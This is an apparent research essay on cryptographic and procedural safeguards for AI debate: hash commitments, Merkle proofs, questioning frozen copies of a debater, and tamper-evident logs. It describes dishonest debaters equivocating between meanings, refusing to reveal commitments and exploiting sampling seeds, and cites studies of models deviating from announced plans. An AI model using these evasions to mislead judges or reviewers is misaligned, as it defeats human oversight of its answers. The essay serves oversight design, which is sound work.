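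Schuh prevents copying by having each juror commit to H(vote ‖ salt ‖ juror key), where the salt is the random value and the key identifies the juror. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula without this protection. In its system, independent evaluators score language models and earn more the closer their score is to the median. Each evaluator commits to Hash(score ‖ salt), which is meant to prevent free-riding. Unless the software has another check, an evaluator could copy a competitor's hash, wait for the competitor to open it and then submit the same score and salt.

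The session identifier stops debaters from copying between debates. Without it, if ten debates on the same question run in parallel, the second debater in one could copy from the second debater in another, since their roles match. The round number stops a debater from presenting an old commitment as a new one. It also makes sense to compute the session identifier from the question and the rules, so that no one can attach Alice's "yes" to a question she never saw.

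Joining the fields without marking where each one ends can break binding. Suppose the protocol allows *r* to have any length, and Alice commits to *r* followed by "not guilty". Later she claims "not " was the end of her random value and her answer was "guilty". The bytes are identical, so the hash is too, and Alice has changed her answer without finding a collision. Fixing *r* at exactly 32 bytes prevents this trick. Putting each field's length in front of it prevents similar tricks with other fields.

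Loose encoding can also make an honest debater's answer fail the hash check. In UTF-8, the "ç" in "Curaçao" can be stored as a single two-byte character or as a plain "c" followed by a combining mark, which takes three bytes. The two versions look the same on screen but have different hashes. A stray line break at the end of an answer also changes the hash.

One way to avoid this is to commit to a few fixed fields instead of free text. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar approach to get several agents to agree. Its protocol extracts a structured object from each agent's message, with fields such as the verdict, the confidence and a list of evidence. The agents then agree on a value computed from that object, so differences in wording don't matter.

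### When to publish the answer instead

If the questioner may see the answer, Alice can publish it with a signature. Her signed message should still include the session, role and round, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. She needs no random value, and there is no commitment that she might later fail to open.

Fixing the answer also helps the honest debater less if the answer stays hidden throughout the questioning. In the example of the hidden 5, the honest debater always beats a liar that has openly declared 6 or 8, but always loses to one that can wait to choose. If the liar secretly commits to one of the two digits at random, the honest debater has to guess which piece of the picture to reveal and wins half the time.

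Binding a debater to a hidden answer therefore achieves only half of what an open declaration does here. The other half comes from the honest debater knowing which lie to target. Hiding the answer during questioning makes more sense when the questions shouldn't depend on it, for example when one person has to question both debaters in the same way.

A signature proves what a debater declared, but the debater may still abandon it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games in which each agent stated a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of departures from an announcement were already in the private plan. The same model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation depending on the game. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated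 them as non-binding, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round. The same mismatch could arise in a debate between models from different companies, so the rules should state what happens to a debater that abandons its declared answer.

### Answering at the same time

The best reason to hide an answer is to stop the second debater from choosing its own answer in response. Alice and Bob each send a commitment, and each opens its own only after receiving the other's signed commitment. It doesn't matter who commits first, because the other side can't learn anything useful from the first hash. They don't need a trusted referee to hold both answers and release them together.

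Irving and colleagues list simultaneous statements as one of three ways to remove any advantage from moving first or second. The others are to play each debate twice, reversing the order the second time, or to give one side extra points, as in Go. They warn that simultaneous debate may be noisier or harder to learn.

Several experiments already use simultaneous rounds, in which each debater writes without seeing the other's speech for that round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used them because earlier work suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models debated policy motions in pairs, and each wrote its opening speech before seeing its opponent's case.

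The order also affects which models do well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each received similar ratings whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or took turns. GPT-4o did substantially better when they spoke simultaneously, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they took turns.

In experiments like these, software can hold back each message, so hashes would add little while one team controls both models. Hashes become useful when two organisations each run their own debater and neither trusts the other to answer before seeing its opponent's answer.

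If debaters commit to every statement, three rounds take twelve messages instead of six, each reply arrives a round late, and neither side can answer the other's final statement. Hiding only the opening answers and then taking turns in the open may be enough. In the hidden-digit experiment, declaring the digits in advance removed most of the advantage of moving second, even though the debaters still took turns revealing pixels.

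### Opening one page of a long answer

Some answers are too long for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing. They propose that each debater choose its full response at the start, and that the debaters then reveal small parts of either response. They propose the same for long questions, on the condition that the revealed material cannot be a lie, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown.

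A Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many pieces into one root, can enforce this condition for a debater's own text. Bob splits his summary into 100 pages and draws a separate random value for each. The hash of page *i* is

hᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ rᵢ ‖ pageᵢ)

Bob builds the tree from these hashes and puts its root in place of the answer in the formula for *c*. To open page 37, he sends the page, its random value, the *r* from the main formula and at most seven sibling hashes (224 bytes). The arbiter can then confirm that this text was page 37 of Bob's answer from the start. Every page needs its own random value because the proof includes hashes of other parts of the tree, and without that value a reader could guess the contents of a short page and check the guess against its hash.

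The rest of the summary stays hidden from the arbiter, but Alice needs all of it, because Irving and colleagues want her to be able to warn that Bob's answer would have bad consequences while most of it is still hidden. Bob should therefore give Alice every page and every random value before the debate starts. Once she has checked them against the root, she can open any page herself.

Irving and colleagues also describe a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The arbiter needs only those three passages. In a proof of 4,096 pages, verifying each passage would take twelve hashes, or 384 bytes.

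The same method works for very large questions, such as one about the 10-gigapixel image of the sky that Irving and colleagues mention. The image would make a million tiles of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a proof of twenty hashes. Here, whoever asks the question should publish the root, because a debater who supplied it could commit to a doctored image and then reveal parts of it with valid proofs. Likewise, a commitment to "the coin landed heads" doesn't show how the coin landed.

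Opening a page proves that its text is part of the answer, but it can't rule out relevant text on other pages. If Alice claims that Bob's summary never mentions inflation, she can't confirm this by opening a single page, though Bob can refute her by opening one that mentions it. If Alice opens page 37 and ignores a qualification on page 38, Bob can open page 38 to show the qualification.

Some evidence suggests that authentic passages help a weak judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could support their arguments with quotations from a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges were less accurate without the quotations, since a debater defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge in that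 comparison, so a human judge might respond differently.

A debater can build a hash tree only from text it has already written, so some answers are too long to commit to this way. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many primes lie below a large number. Alice states a total, Bob picks the half of the range where he thinks her count is wrong, and they keep halving until a single number remains. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Alice could not write out the count for every interval in advance, but she can commit to each count as the debate reaches it, which takes about a hundred steps.

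### When a debater refuses to open

In a simultaneous exchange, someone usually opens last. If Alice opens first and Bob sees that her answer is better than his, he can claim to have lost his random value. Without that value, the hash still hides his answer from everyone else, and they cannot tell his claim from a genuine crash.

The simplest remedy is to make a debater forfeit if it doesn't open its commitment by the deadline. Bob should then open whenever he still has some chance of winning. But if he is certain to lose anyway, he loses nothing more by refusing, and his answer never enters the record. A reviewer measuring how often debaters lie would then miss some of the clearest cases. Scoring a refusal below an ordinary defeat would give Bob a reason to open even when he is sure to lose.

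Schuh's jurors deposit money before they can serve, and those who fail to reveal a vote lose some of it. If an outside service breaks down, such as the one that supplies randomness for choosing jurors, the parties get their fees back and the system issues no ruling. A debate similarly needs to distinguish a debater's silence from a host's failure, which may be hard in practice. A losing debater can fake an outage if unclear cases void the debate, and a host can defeat a debater by dropping its message if they count as forfeits.

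With escrow, the answer can be released even if Bob refuses to reveal it. Before the exchange, he gives his answer and random value to a third party, who checks them against *c* and releases them at the deadline. This again requires a trusted party, who might leak the answer to Alice or lose it. Bob can reduce the risk by splitting the answer and random value among five holders so that any three can reconstruct them. Three holders would then have to collude to leak the answer early, and three would have to disappear to block its release.

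With timed release, Bob encrypts his answer so that others can read it after a set time without his help. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) uses this for elections in which voters may delegate their votes. The system keeps each choice secret during voting, reveals all choices for the count, and lets coerced voters secretly change theirs before the reveal. A debate would have to remove that last feature, since the commitment should prevent Bob from secretly changing his answer.

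Time-lock puzzles, another form of timed release, hide a message behind a calculation with a predictable number of steps, each depending on the one before. Someone has to do the calculation, and a faster computer finishes early. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) combines such puzzles with hash commitments to catch a misbehaving server. A debate could use both in a similar way. If Bob locks nonsense in the puzzle, the result won't match *c*, and everyone will know he cheated. His real answer will still be missing, so timed release needs forfeiture as a fallback.

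Forfeiture is probably enough for a short debate where only the result matters. Escrow or timed release is worth the trouble if a reviewer will need every answer months later, but neither is necessary for a long answer whose pages the opponent already holds.

### Commitments in experiments so far

Searches in October 2026 found no debate experiment with language models that used cryptographic commitments. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) prints the first twelve characters of the hashes of some debate records, but only so that readers can match files. Twelve hexadecimal characters hold 48 bits, so someone could create two records with the same prefix after about 2²⁴ (17 million) attempts. To make a binding commitment, the debater would have to publish the full hash before the questioning.

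The closest example found is a commitment to a judge's score. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, asked seven language models to score answers from three models, with and without being told which model wrote each one. They then built a prototype on a test blockchain in which a judge commits to a hash of its score and a salt, learns which model wrote the answer, and then opens the score.

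The evidence that judges need this safeguard is weak. On factual questions, one of 18 pairings of judge and answering model showed a significant difference at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. On subjective questions, two of 18 did. Some effects on politically sensitive questions were larger, such as a 7-point rise in one judge's scores, but they came from small samples.

The prototype can prove that a judge fixed its score before the system disclosed the other model's name, but the judge might still have recognised that model's style. Likewise, if Bob commits to his answer before Alice opens hers, a reviewer can confirm the order but cannot rule out that he learned her answer some other way.

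## Questioning a frozen copy of the debater

A hash commits a debater to the words of an answer, but not to their meaning. A cross-examiner can fix the meaning too by questioning a frozen copy, which is the debater restored to an earlier state.

### One claim with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with human debaters. Two people who knew some physics argued over a short, tricky puzzle in front of a judge who knew less, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. In free-form debates, that person could often avoid taking a clear position. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg froze unevenly, one dishonest debater pretended not to know what uneven density meant and asked a new question.

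The researchers tried several stricter formats, including precommitment, formal styles of argument, and recursive debates that narrow to one disputed claim at a time, but all of them had problems with ambiguity.

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish Y. It asserts X, and it asserts that X implies Y. But X has two readings:

- X₁ is true but does not imply Y.
- X₂ implies Y but is false.

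The debater says it meant X₁ when the opponent attacks X, and X₂ when the opponent attacks the step from X to Y. This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

If a statement had only two readings, the opponent could ask which one the debater meant. The trick is harder to stop when the judge can't read enough text to rule out every convenient reading. In these debates, a claim and its supporting points had to fit into 250 characters, so even honest debaters couldn't avoid vague phrases.

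A cryptographic commitment to X doesn't help, because X is the same string of bytes under both readings and so has the same hash. Writing out every clarification in advance isn't practical either. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes recalls considering a rule that debaters must list every claim they will need and then argue only by citing that list. She dropped it because a hostile opponent can always find a question that the list doesn't cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

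### How the questioning works

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), recommend saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. Under the earlier rules of Barnes and colleagues, the questioning then runs as follows:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The system restores the debater who wrote that text to its state directly afterwards.
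3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may repeat the question to fresh copies a moderate number of times, such as ten.
5. The questioner may show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument of its own. The transcript also names the debater under examination.

Barnes explains to Filan that this procedure defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it.

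In the published example, a debate about counting primes, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It supports this by claiming that there are five up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, it counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10".

| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Are there two? | Does adding the counts give the number of primes up to 10? |
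|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 appears in both counts |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | No | Yes, if both counts are right |

Before making any objection, the honest debater asks a copy to define the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to including it. A copy that can't tell which attack is coming can't pick the safe reading. If several copies had given different definitions, the honest debater could have quoted the contradiction.

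The same method applies to the iceberg debate, where the dishonest debater argued that escaping air makes the iceberg sink lower, which increases its displacement and makes water spill over. Barnes and colleagues suggest asking a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air or only the ice. If the phrase includes only the ice, an increase in the ice's displacement doesn't prove that total displacement rises. If it also includes the air, the opponent can point out that the air escapes rather than sinking.

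A copy might also refuse to say whether it accepts a claim. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs specific claims to make an argument, so the opponent can quote the refusal when the debater later relies on that claim. They hope this will work, but acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may defeat the method.

The experimental support is thin. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They write that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but give no accuracy figures for debates with and without it.

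### How frozen answers reach NEXP

The theoretical case is stronger. Plain debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, because a program could search every possible debate by backtracking, with only enough memory for a single transcript.

NEXP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a written solution that a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

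Barnes and colleagues link to a separate document for the proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP. A standard NEXP problem illustrates the idea. A short program generates a huge list of conditions on 2¹⁰⁰ yes/no variables, each forbidding one combination of values for three of the variables. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition.

Suppose Alice claims that such an assignment exists and Bob denies it. Alice can't write out 2¹⁰⁰ values, and no arbiter could read them. So Bob names one condition and asks each of three frozen copies of Alice for the value of a different variable in it. The arbiter checks whether the three replies form the combination that the condition forbids.

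Bob asks each copy about only one variable, without revealing the condition he chose or what he asked the other copies. If the copies answer without randomness, their replies are equivalent to a table of 2¹⁰⁰ values that Alice filled in before the questioning began. If some assignment satisfies every condition, Alice can answer from it and Bob will find no violation. Otherwise, every table violates at least one condition, which Bob can name.

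Bob can still catch Alice if she randomizes her answers. The likelier answer for each variable forms a table, and some condition fails under that table. For each of the condition's three variables, a copy gives the table's value at least half the time. If Bob can ask about each variable ten times and choose which answer to show, he gets all three values with probability at least (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)³, or about 99.7%. If Alice is honest and always answers from a satisfying assignment, he can't show a failed condition however often he asks.

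Multi-prover interactive proofs use the same idea. A verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, so neither can adapt its replies to what the other has heard. Their answers also behave like tables fixed in advance. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has such a proof.

In a multi-prover proof, the provers may cooperate to fool the verifier, which has to catch them with its own random questions. Cross-examination instead relies on an opposing debater who gains by finding a flaw. This stronger assumption is useful when a person judges, because the 1991 proof rewrites the problem as algebra and nobody can rewrite human judgement that way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some of the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. Competition between the provers can restore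 efficient checking.

"Cross-examination" has another meaning in some recent theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses it for a game that needs no frozen copy, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other points to a single step for the verifier to check.

### What changes with real debaters

The NEXP result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know a satisfying assignment if there is one, and Bob has to find a violated condition in an exponentially long list.

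*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) defines what it means for a method to reach a complexity class. A person limited to polynomial time must be able to follow some strategy under which every optimal model gives correct answers, though the person may be unable to check any particular answer. One reader objected that no physical machine will play optimally on problems this hard, so the proofs can't establish that real trained models are safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. The objection carries more weight for someone reading a debate record, because the debaters in it were not optimal.

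Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found, to show that a limited debater may be unable to locate the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the claims are clear and every copy of the dishonest debater can repeat them consistently.

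They doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, who might understand that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. But their debaters built physics arguments with the same weakness, and those were much harder to tell from honest ones.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA. For these problems, a debater can write out a solution of polynomial length, and a randomized polynomial-time check can verify it.

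In the discussion below their post, a reader proposed a simpler protocol in which each debater writes out its whole argument first and the opponent may then quote from it. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it can only solve problems in the complexity class MA.

A debater can commit to such a document with the hash tree described earlier. For real models, then, complexity theory gives little reason to prefer a frozen copy to a long committed document. The copy still has practical advantages, because it can explain a phrase the document left vague and produces an explanation only when asked.

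### Ten attempts and one quotation

Repeated questions are harmless in the proof because an honest debater never wavers. Language models usually sample their words at random, so the earlier problem of honest slips returns. If each of *k* independent attempts departs from the debater's usual answer with probability *p*, the chance of at least one deviant answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of a deviant answer, *p* | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
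|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

Questioning the frozen copy ten times will almost always expose a debater that switches between two meanings at random. But if an honest debater slips once in twenty answers, ten attempts will also give its opponent a damaging quotation about 40% of the time. The honest debater could then lose the whole debate, because Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught in a convincing lie or misleading statement should lose.

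It would be better to show the judge how the ten answers divided. For example, a debater could count as inconsistent only if two different answers each appeared at least three times. An honest debater with a 5% slip rate would then look inconsistent about 1% of the time. A debater that chose between two meanings at random would be caught 89% of the time, slightly less often than under the old rule.

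Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use repetition when human judgement is random, but they repeat the whole protocol and take the majority result, so nobody can choose which run counts.

Someone has to decide which answers agree before they can be counted. If one copy says "dog" and another says "canine", the difference usually doesn't matter, but in a dispute about wolves it might. The questioner could avoid some arguments over which answers agree by offering fixed choices, as in the question about ice and air.

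A limit of ten attempts per question also lets the opponent keep looking for a slip by asking more questions. If an honest debater slips 1% of the time and the opponent asks twenty different questions ten times each, the chance of at least one slip is 87%. The opponent can get the same effect by rewording one question twenty times, if each version counts as a new question. A limit on attempts across the whole debate would prevent this.

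The theoretical defence of choosing an answer depends on *p* being zero for an honest debater. A protocol could estimate *p* beforehand by asking copies about statements that nobody disputes. If the debater's answers vary on those statements, a single contradiction later in the debate is very weak evidence.

### What a frozen state contains

Freezing a language model is fairly easy because most models keep nothing between replies except the text that the host supplies again each time. The host can restore an earlier state by supplying only the text up to the disputed statement. But several other things also affect the answer, and a full freeze has to cover them too.

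| Part of the state | What could go wrong in the vacation debate if it changed |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | An updated model explains "expedited service" differently from the one that wrote it. |
| Prompt, including standing instructions | A new instruction tells Bob's copy to prefer the broadest reading of his words. |
| Transcript prefix, with any private notes | Alice's later objection slips in, and the copy adapts to it. If Bob's notes are missing, the copy has to guess what he meant. |
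| Sampling settings | A higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, causes more slips. |
| Random seed | The host reruns the copy with new seeds until it gives a convenient answer. |
| Tool state, such as files and search results | The copy looks up passport times and finds a page that changed after Bob spoke. |

The prefix should include everything Bob could see right after writing the statement, even if the judge never sees it. If Bob reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing "two weeks", those private notes may show whether he was counting working days. A copy without them may honestly give the other answer.

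A hash can fix this list in the same way as it fixes an answer. With each statement, the debater or its host can publish a signed value such as

f = H(session ‖ role ‖ round ‖ r ‖ w ‖ m ‖ t ‖ g ‖ s ‖ u)

where *r* is a fresh random value as before, *w*, *m*, *t*, *g* and *u* are the hashes of the weights, prompt, transcript prefix, sampling settings and tool state, and *s* is the seed. The weights stay the same throughout the debate, so the host needs to hash them only once.

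Nobody can recover the weights, notes and files from *f* alone, so somebody has to keep them. A reviewer who arrives a year later may find that the company has retired the model. The value *f* also doesn't prove that the named model produced the answer.

Rerunning the copy can also produce a different answer from the logged one when nobody has tampered with the log. Different hardware can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. A single mismatch therefore doesn't prove fraud. It would be more suspicious if several reruns all gave an answer with a different meaning from the logged one.

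The seed needs particular care when a questioner may ask repeatedly. If every attempt uses the stored seed, the same question will normally produce the same answer ten times, and the repetition can't reveal whether the debater was choosing at random. If the host picks a new seed each time, it can discard answers it doesn't like. A compromise is to compute the seed for attempt *j* as

seedⱼ = H(s ‖ question ‖ j)

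This gives every attempt its own seed and lets a reviewer repeat any of them. Neither debater should be able to choose *s* on its own. A questioner who knows *s* and can run the model privately could still search for a wording that produces a slip, so the protocol should keep *s* secret until the questioning ends.

Each round of questioning also creates a branch from an earlier statement in the main debate, and the log has to keep that branch separate. Otherwise the copy's answer may look like something the debater said after hearing every objection.

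### Substitutes for people

Nobody can save a copy of a person. Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes so that they could test the rules with human debaters.

With backtracking, if Alice asks Bob a cross-examination question and his answer surprises her, the debate returns to the round she asked about. Bob confirms what his words mean, and both continue from there, with Alice free to choose different moves. Once a debate ends without another surprise, each side could predict every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as if both had committed to those answers at the start.

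This depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, and the debate would never end. The debaters also need to discuss what they mean beforehand so that real surprises are rare.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room before the debate. Alice and Bob write notes on what they mean, which they can both read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument, she challenges him. Bob's partner returns, reads the debate and notes up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is right.

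Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and readers of their post soon found problems. The two answers might be identical or differ only in style. A blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose the debate should challenge even when it suspects nothing. The challenge also brings in a partner who has read everything, which could help the challenging team if play continues. One reader called the guessing problem a fatal flaw because a pointless challenge should almost never succeed.

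The same reader proposed using yes/no questions and awarding the debate to Alice whenever Bob and his partner disagree. But Bob's team could agree to say "yes" to everything. Reversing some of the partner's questions at random would defeat that plan unless the team could detect the reversal. For example, Bob might be asked "is it a dog?" and his partner "is it not a dog?" Alice could also win by asking something so obscure that two honest partners would probably disagree.

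Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version that removes the reward for blind guessing. When Alice asks a question about an earlier statement, Bob's teammate answers it after seeing the debate only up to that statement. Bob therefore has a reason to write clear notes about how he wants his words explained. Honest teammates can still disagree, and may well do so more often than two copies of one model, since they share only what Bob wrote down.

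Backtracking suits cooperative researchers exploring an argument, because it shows what perfect commitment would have produced. The revised team version is a closer test of frozen copies, since the person answering really doesn't know what happened next.

### Copies that must agree

A dishonest debater wants to choose a meaning its opponent can't predict, but it also needs all its copies to choose the same one. Barnes and colleagues worry that this conflict leaves the game without an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by switching.

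They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they cannot coordinate without the other team finding out.

If both players on a team always choose rock, the other team predicts this and plays paper. If each player instead chooses at random with equal chances, the teammates match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock beats this random team with probability 7/9, because the random team fails to match in 2/3 of games and matches on scissors in another 1/9. But always playing rock still loses to paper, so no strategy is stable.

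Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which each player picks at random. The team game has none because both teammates must use the same strategy but make their random choices separately. A secret seed shared by the copies of one debater would solve this, since they could all pick the same random move. In a debate, a dishonest debater could use such a seed to choose one meaning at random and keep to it. The opponent could no longer predict the choice, but could learn it by asking.

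Without a shared secret, training might keep cycling as the debater learns one way of shifting its meaning, the opponent learns to expect it, and the debater moves on to another. In the problem with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, an ideal Bob would still beat a dishonest Alice, because every table she could use violates some condition. But a trained model in Bob's place might lose many debates while it learns to recognise her newest evasion.

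## An append-only log for a branching exchange

A commitment fixes one answer, and a frozen copy helps fix what the answer meant. A reviewer also needs to know the order of everything else, including each question to each copy. An append-only log records that order. Parties can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. Designers usually build such a log in layers because no single protection prevents every attack.

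### Chains and signatures

The simplest layer is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. For turn *i*,

eᵢ = session ‖ i ‖ speaker ‖ text ‖ pᵢ₋₁

pᵢ = H(eᵢ)

and the first turn uses a string of zeros for p₀. If someone edits turn 4, its new hash no longer matches the value stored in turn 5. Deleting a turn from the middle or moving one breaks a link in the same way.

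The custodian, whoever stores the record and answers requests for it, can edit turn 4 and then repair the links by putting the new hash into turn 5, rehashing turn 5 and continuing to the end. For a debate of a few dozen turns, a laptop does this almost instantly, and the result is a valid chain. A hash chain alone therefore protects a debate only against accidents and careless editors.

Signatures make the repair much harder. If each debater signs pᵢ for its own turns, the custodian needs a debater's private key to change what that debater said. The signature has to cover the previous hash as well as the text, so that when Bob signs p₄, he also signs the three turns he was answering.

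Alice's signature on turn 5 then covers Bob's words in turn 4, so once she has replied, a custodian who has only Bob's key can't replace turn 4. But an intruder who breaks into the host after the debate and finds both keys can rewrite and re-sign the whole transcript.

### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this problem for machines that are often offline, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank. The wallet and the bank share a secret starting key, A₀. Leaving out some details, the wallet computes three values for entry *j*:

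Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ)

Y is a hash chain. A MAC (message authentication code) is a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute or check. After writing the entry, the wallet permanently erases Aⱼ and keeps only Aⱼ₊₁.

Computing the next key is easy, but working backwards to an earlier one is infeasible. An intruder who arrives after the wallet has erased A₆ finds A₇ and can't use it to forge tags on entries 1 to 6. The bank can still derive every key from A₀ and check the whole log. If the intruder arrives after the wallet writes entry 6 but before it erases A₆, the intruder can forge that entry's tag too.

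This property is called forward integrity. Xing and colleagues credit Bellare and Yee with formally defining it as the requirement that stealing the current key must not undermine earlier entries.

Later entries have no such protection. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder can keep writing valid entries and might log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so the log may not show which entries came before the intrusion.

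A host that is dishonest from the start can keep a copy of A₀ and forge any entry later. Crosby and Wallach think it is more realistic to distrust the log keeper throughout. In a debate, changing keys help against an outside thief but much less against a developer that runs the host and wants one side to win.

Only someone with the secret key can check these tags, and that person can also forge them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticise such schemes for ruling out public verification. They also criticise public-key schemes for requiring heavy computation from both the logger and the verifier. That matters little in a debate of a few dozen turns, so debaters could use signatures whose private keys change in a similar way.

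Schneier and Kelsey's design also lets different readers see different entries. The machine encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ and the entry's type. In a debate, the types might be "public turn" and "private notes". An arbiter could get the keys for public turns only, and a reviewer investigating a frozen copy could get the keys for both types. If the arbiter requests a private note but labels it a public turn, the key it receives won't decrypt the note.

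### Showing where the exchange ended

If the custodian cuts the last two turns from a six-turn debate, the links, signatures and tags on the first four remain valid. Schneier and Kelsey solve this by having the machine write a closing entry with a timestamp and then erase its final key. Someone who takes over the machine later can't write a valid closing entry after turn 4, because the key for position 5 no longer exists.

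The machine also sends A₀ to the trusted computer before normal logging starts, so the trusted computer will have a record that the log existed even if somebody deletes all of it.

A debate's closing entry should state the number of turns and why the debate ended, such as a time limit, an abort or a crash. Both debaters should sign it so that an intruder who controls the host during the debate can't close the log early. When an answer stands unless B objects, B should also sign a "no objection" entry, so a reviewer can tell B's acceptance from a lost objection. A log with no closing entry is incomplete, though the reader can't tell whether a crash or the custodian caused this.

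Storing a log head separately from the log also lets reviewers detect when the final entries are missing. A log head is a signed digest of the whole log at one moment, and it should include the number of entries. A reviewer who has the head of a six-turn log will reject a version with only four turns.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish log heads for AI agents on a public blockchain. Their system groups events into batches called epochs and computes a Merkle root for each. The value it publishes for epoch *t* combines that root, Mₜ, with the previous published value:

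Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next published value won't match the remaining ones. Publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events at 100 events per epoch, or about 0.23 cents per epoch. A six-turn debate would never fill an epoch, so its host should publish a head at the close. Publishing after every turn would cost about 1.4 cents in total at the same price. An intruder with the keys can still rewrite recent turns until the host publishes the next head.

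Two hosts can also hold evidence about each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that exchange their current chain values and log what they receive. If Alice and Bob run on separate hosts that do this every round, no one can shorten one log without being detected unless they also alter the other.

### Proofs from a Merkle log

A reader who wants to check one old turn in a hash chain needs every entry between that turn and the head. With a Merkle tree, the reader needs only a few sibling hashes, which form an inclusion proof. Crosby and Wallach add an incremental proof, called a consistency proof in Certificate Transparency, which shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged.

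Suppose a reviewer saved a head after three turns and later receives one for six. As before, h4 is the hash of turn 4 and h12 covers turns 1 and 2. The custodian sends h12, h3, h4 and h56, and the reviewer computes:

- old root = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h3)
- h34 = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
- new root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)

If both roots match the signed heads, the first three turns are the same in both versions. The same h12 and h3 go into both calculations, so the custodian can't use one version of those turns for the old root and another for the new. The proof is 128 bytes long, and the reviewer checks it without reading any of the turns.

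Crosby and Wallach define tamper evidence by combining the two kinds of proof. If two heads pass the consistency check and inclusion proofs show a turn at position *i* under each head, the two turns must be identical. A custodian that rolls the log back and starts a different history can't produce a consistency proof from the abandoned head to the new one.

This works only if someone kept that head and asks for the proof. Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who adds an entry to send the new head to auditors immediately, and they require every head to have some chance of being audited.

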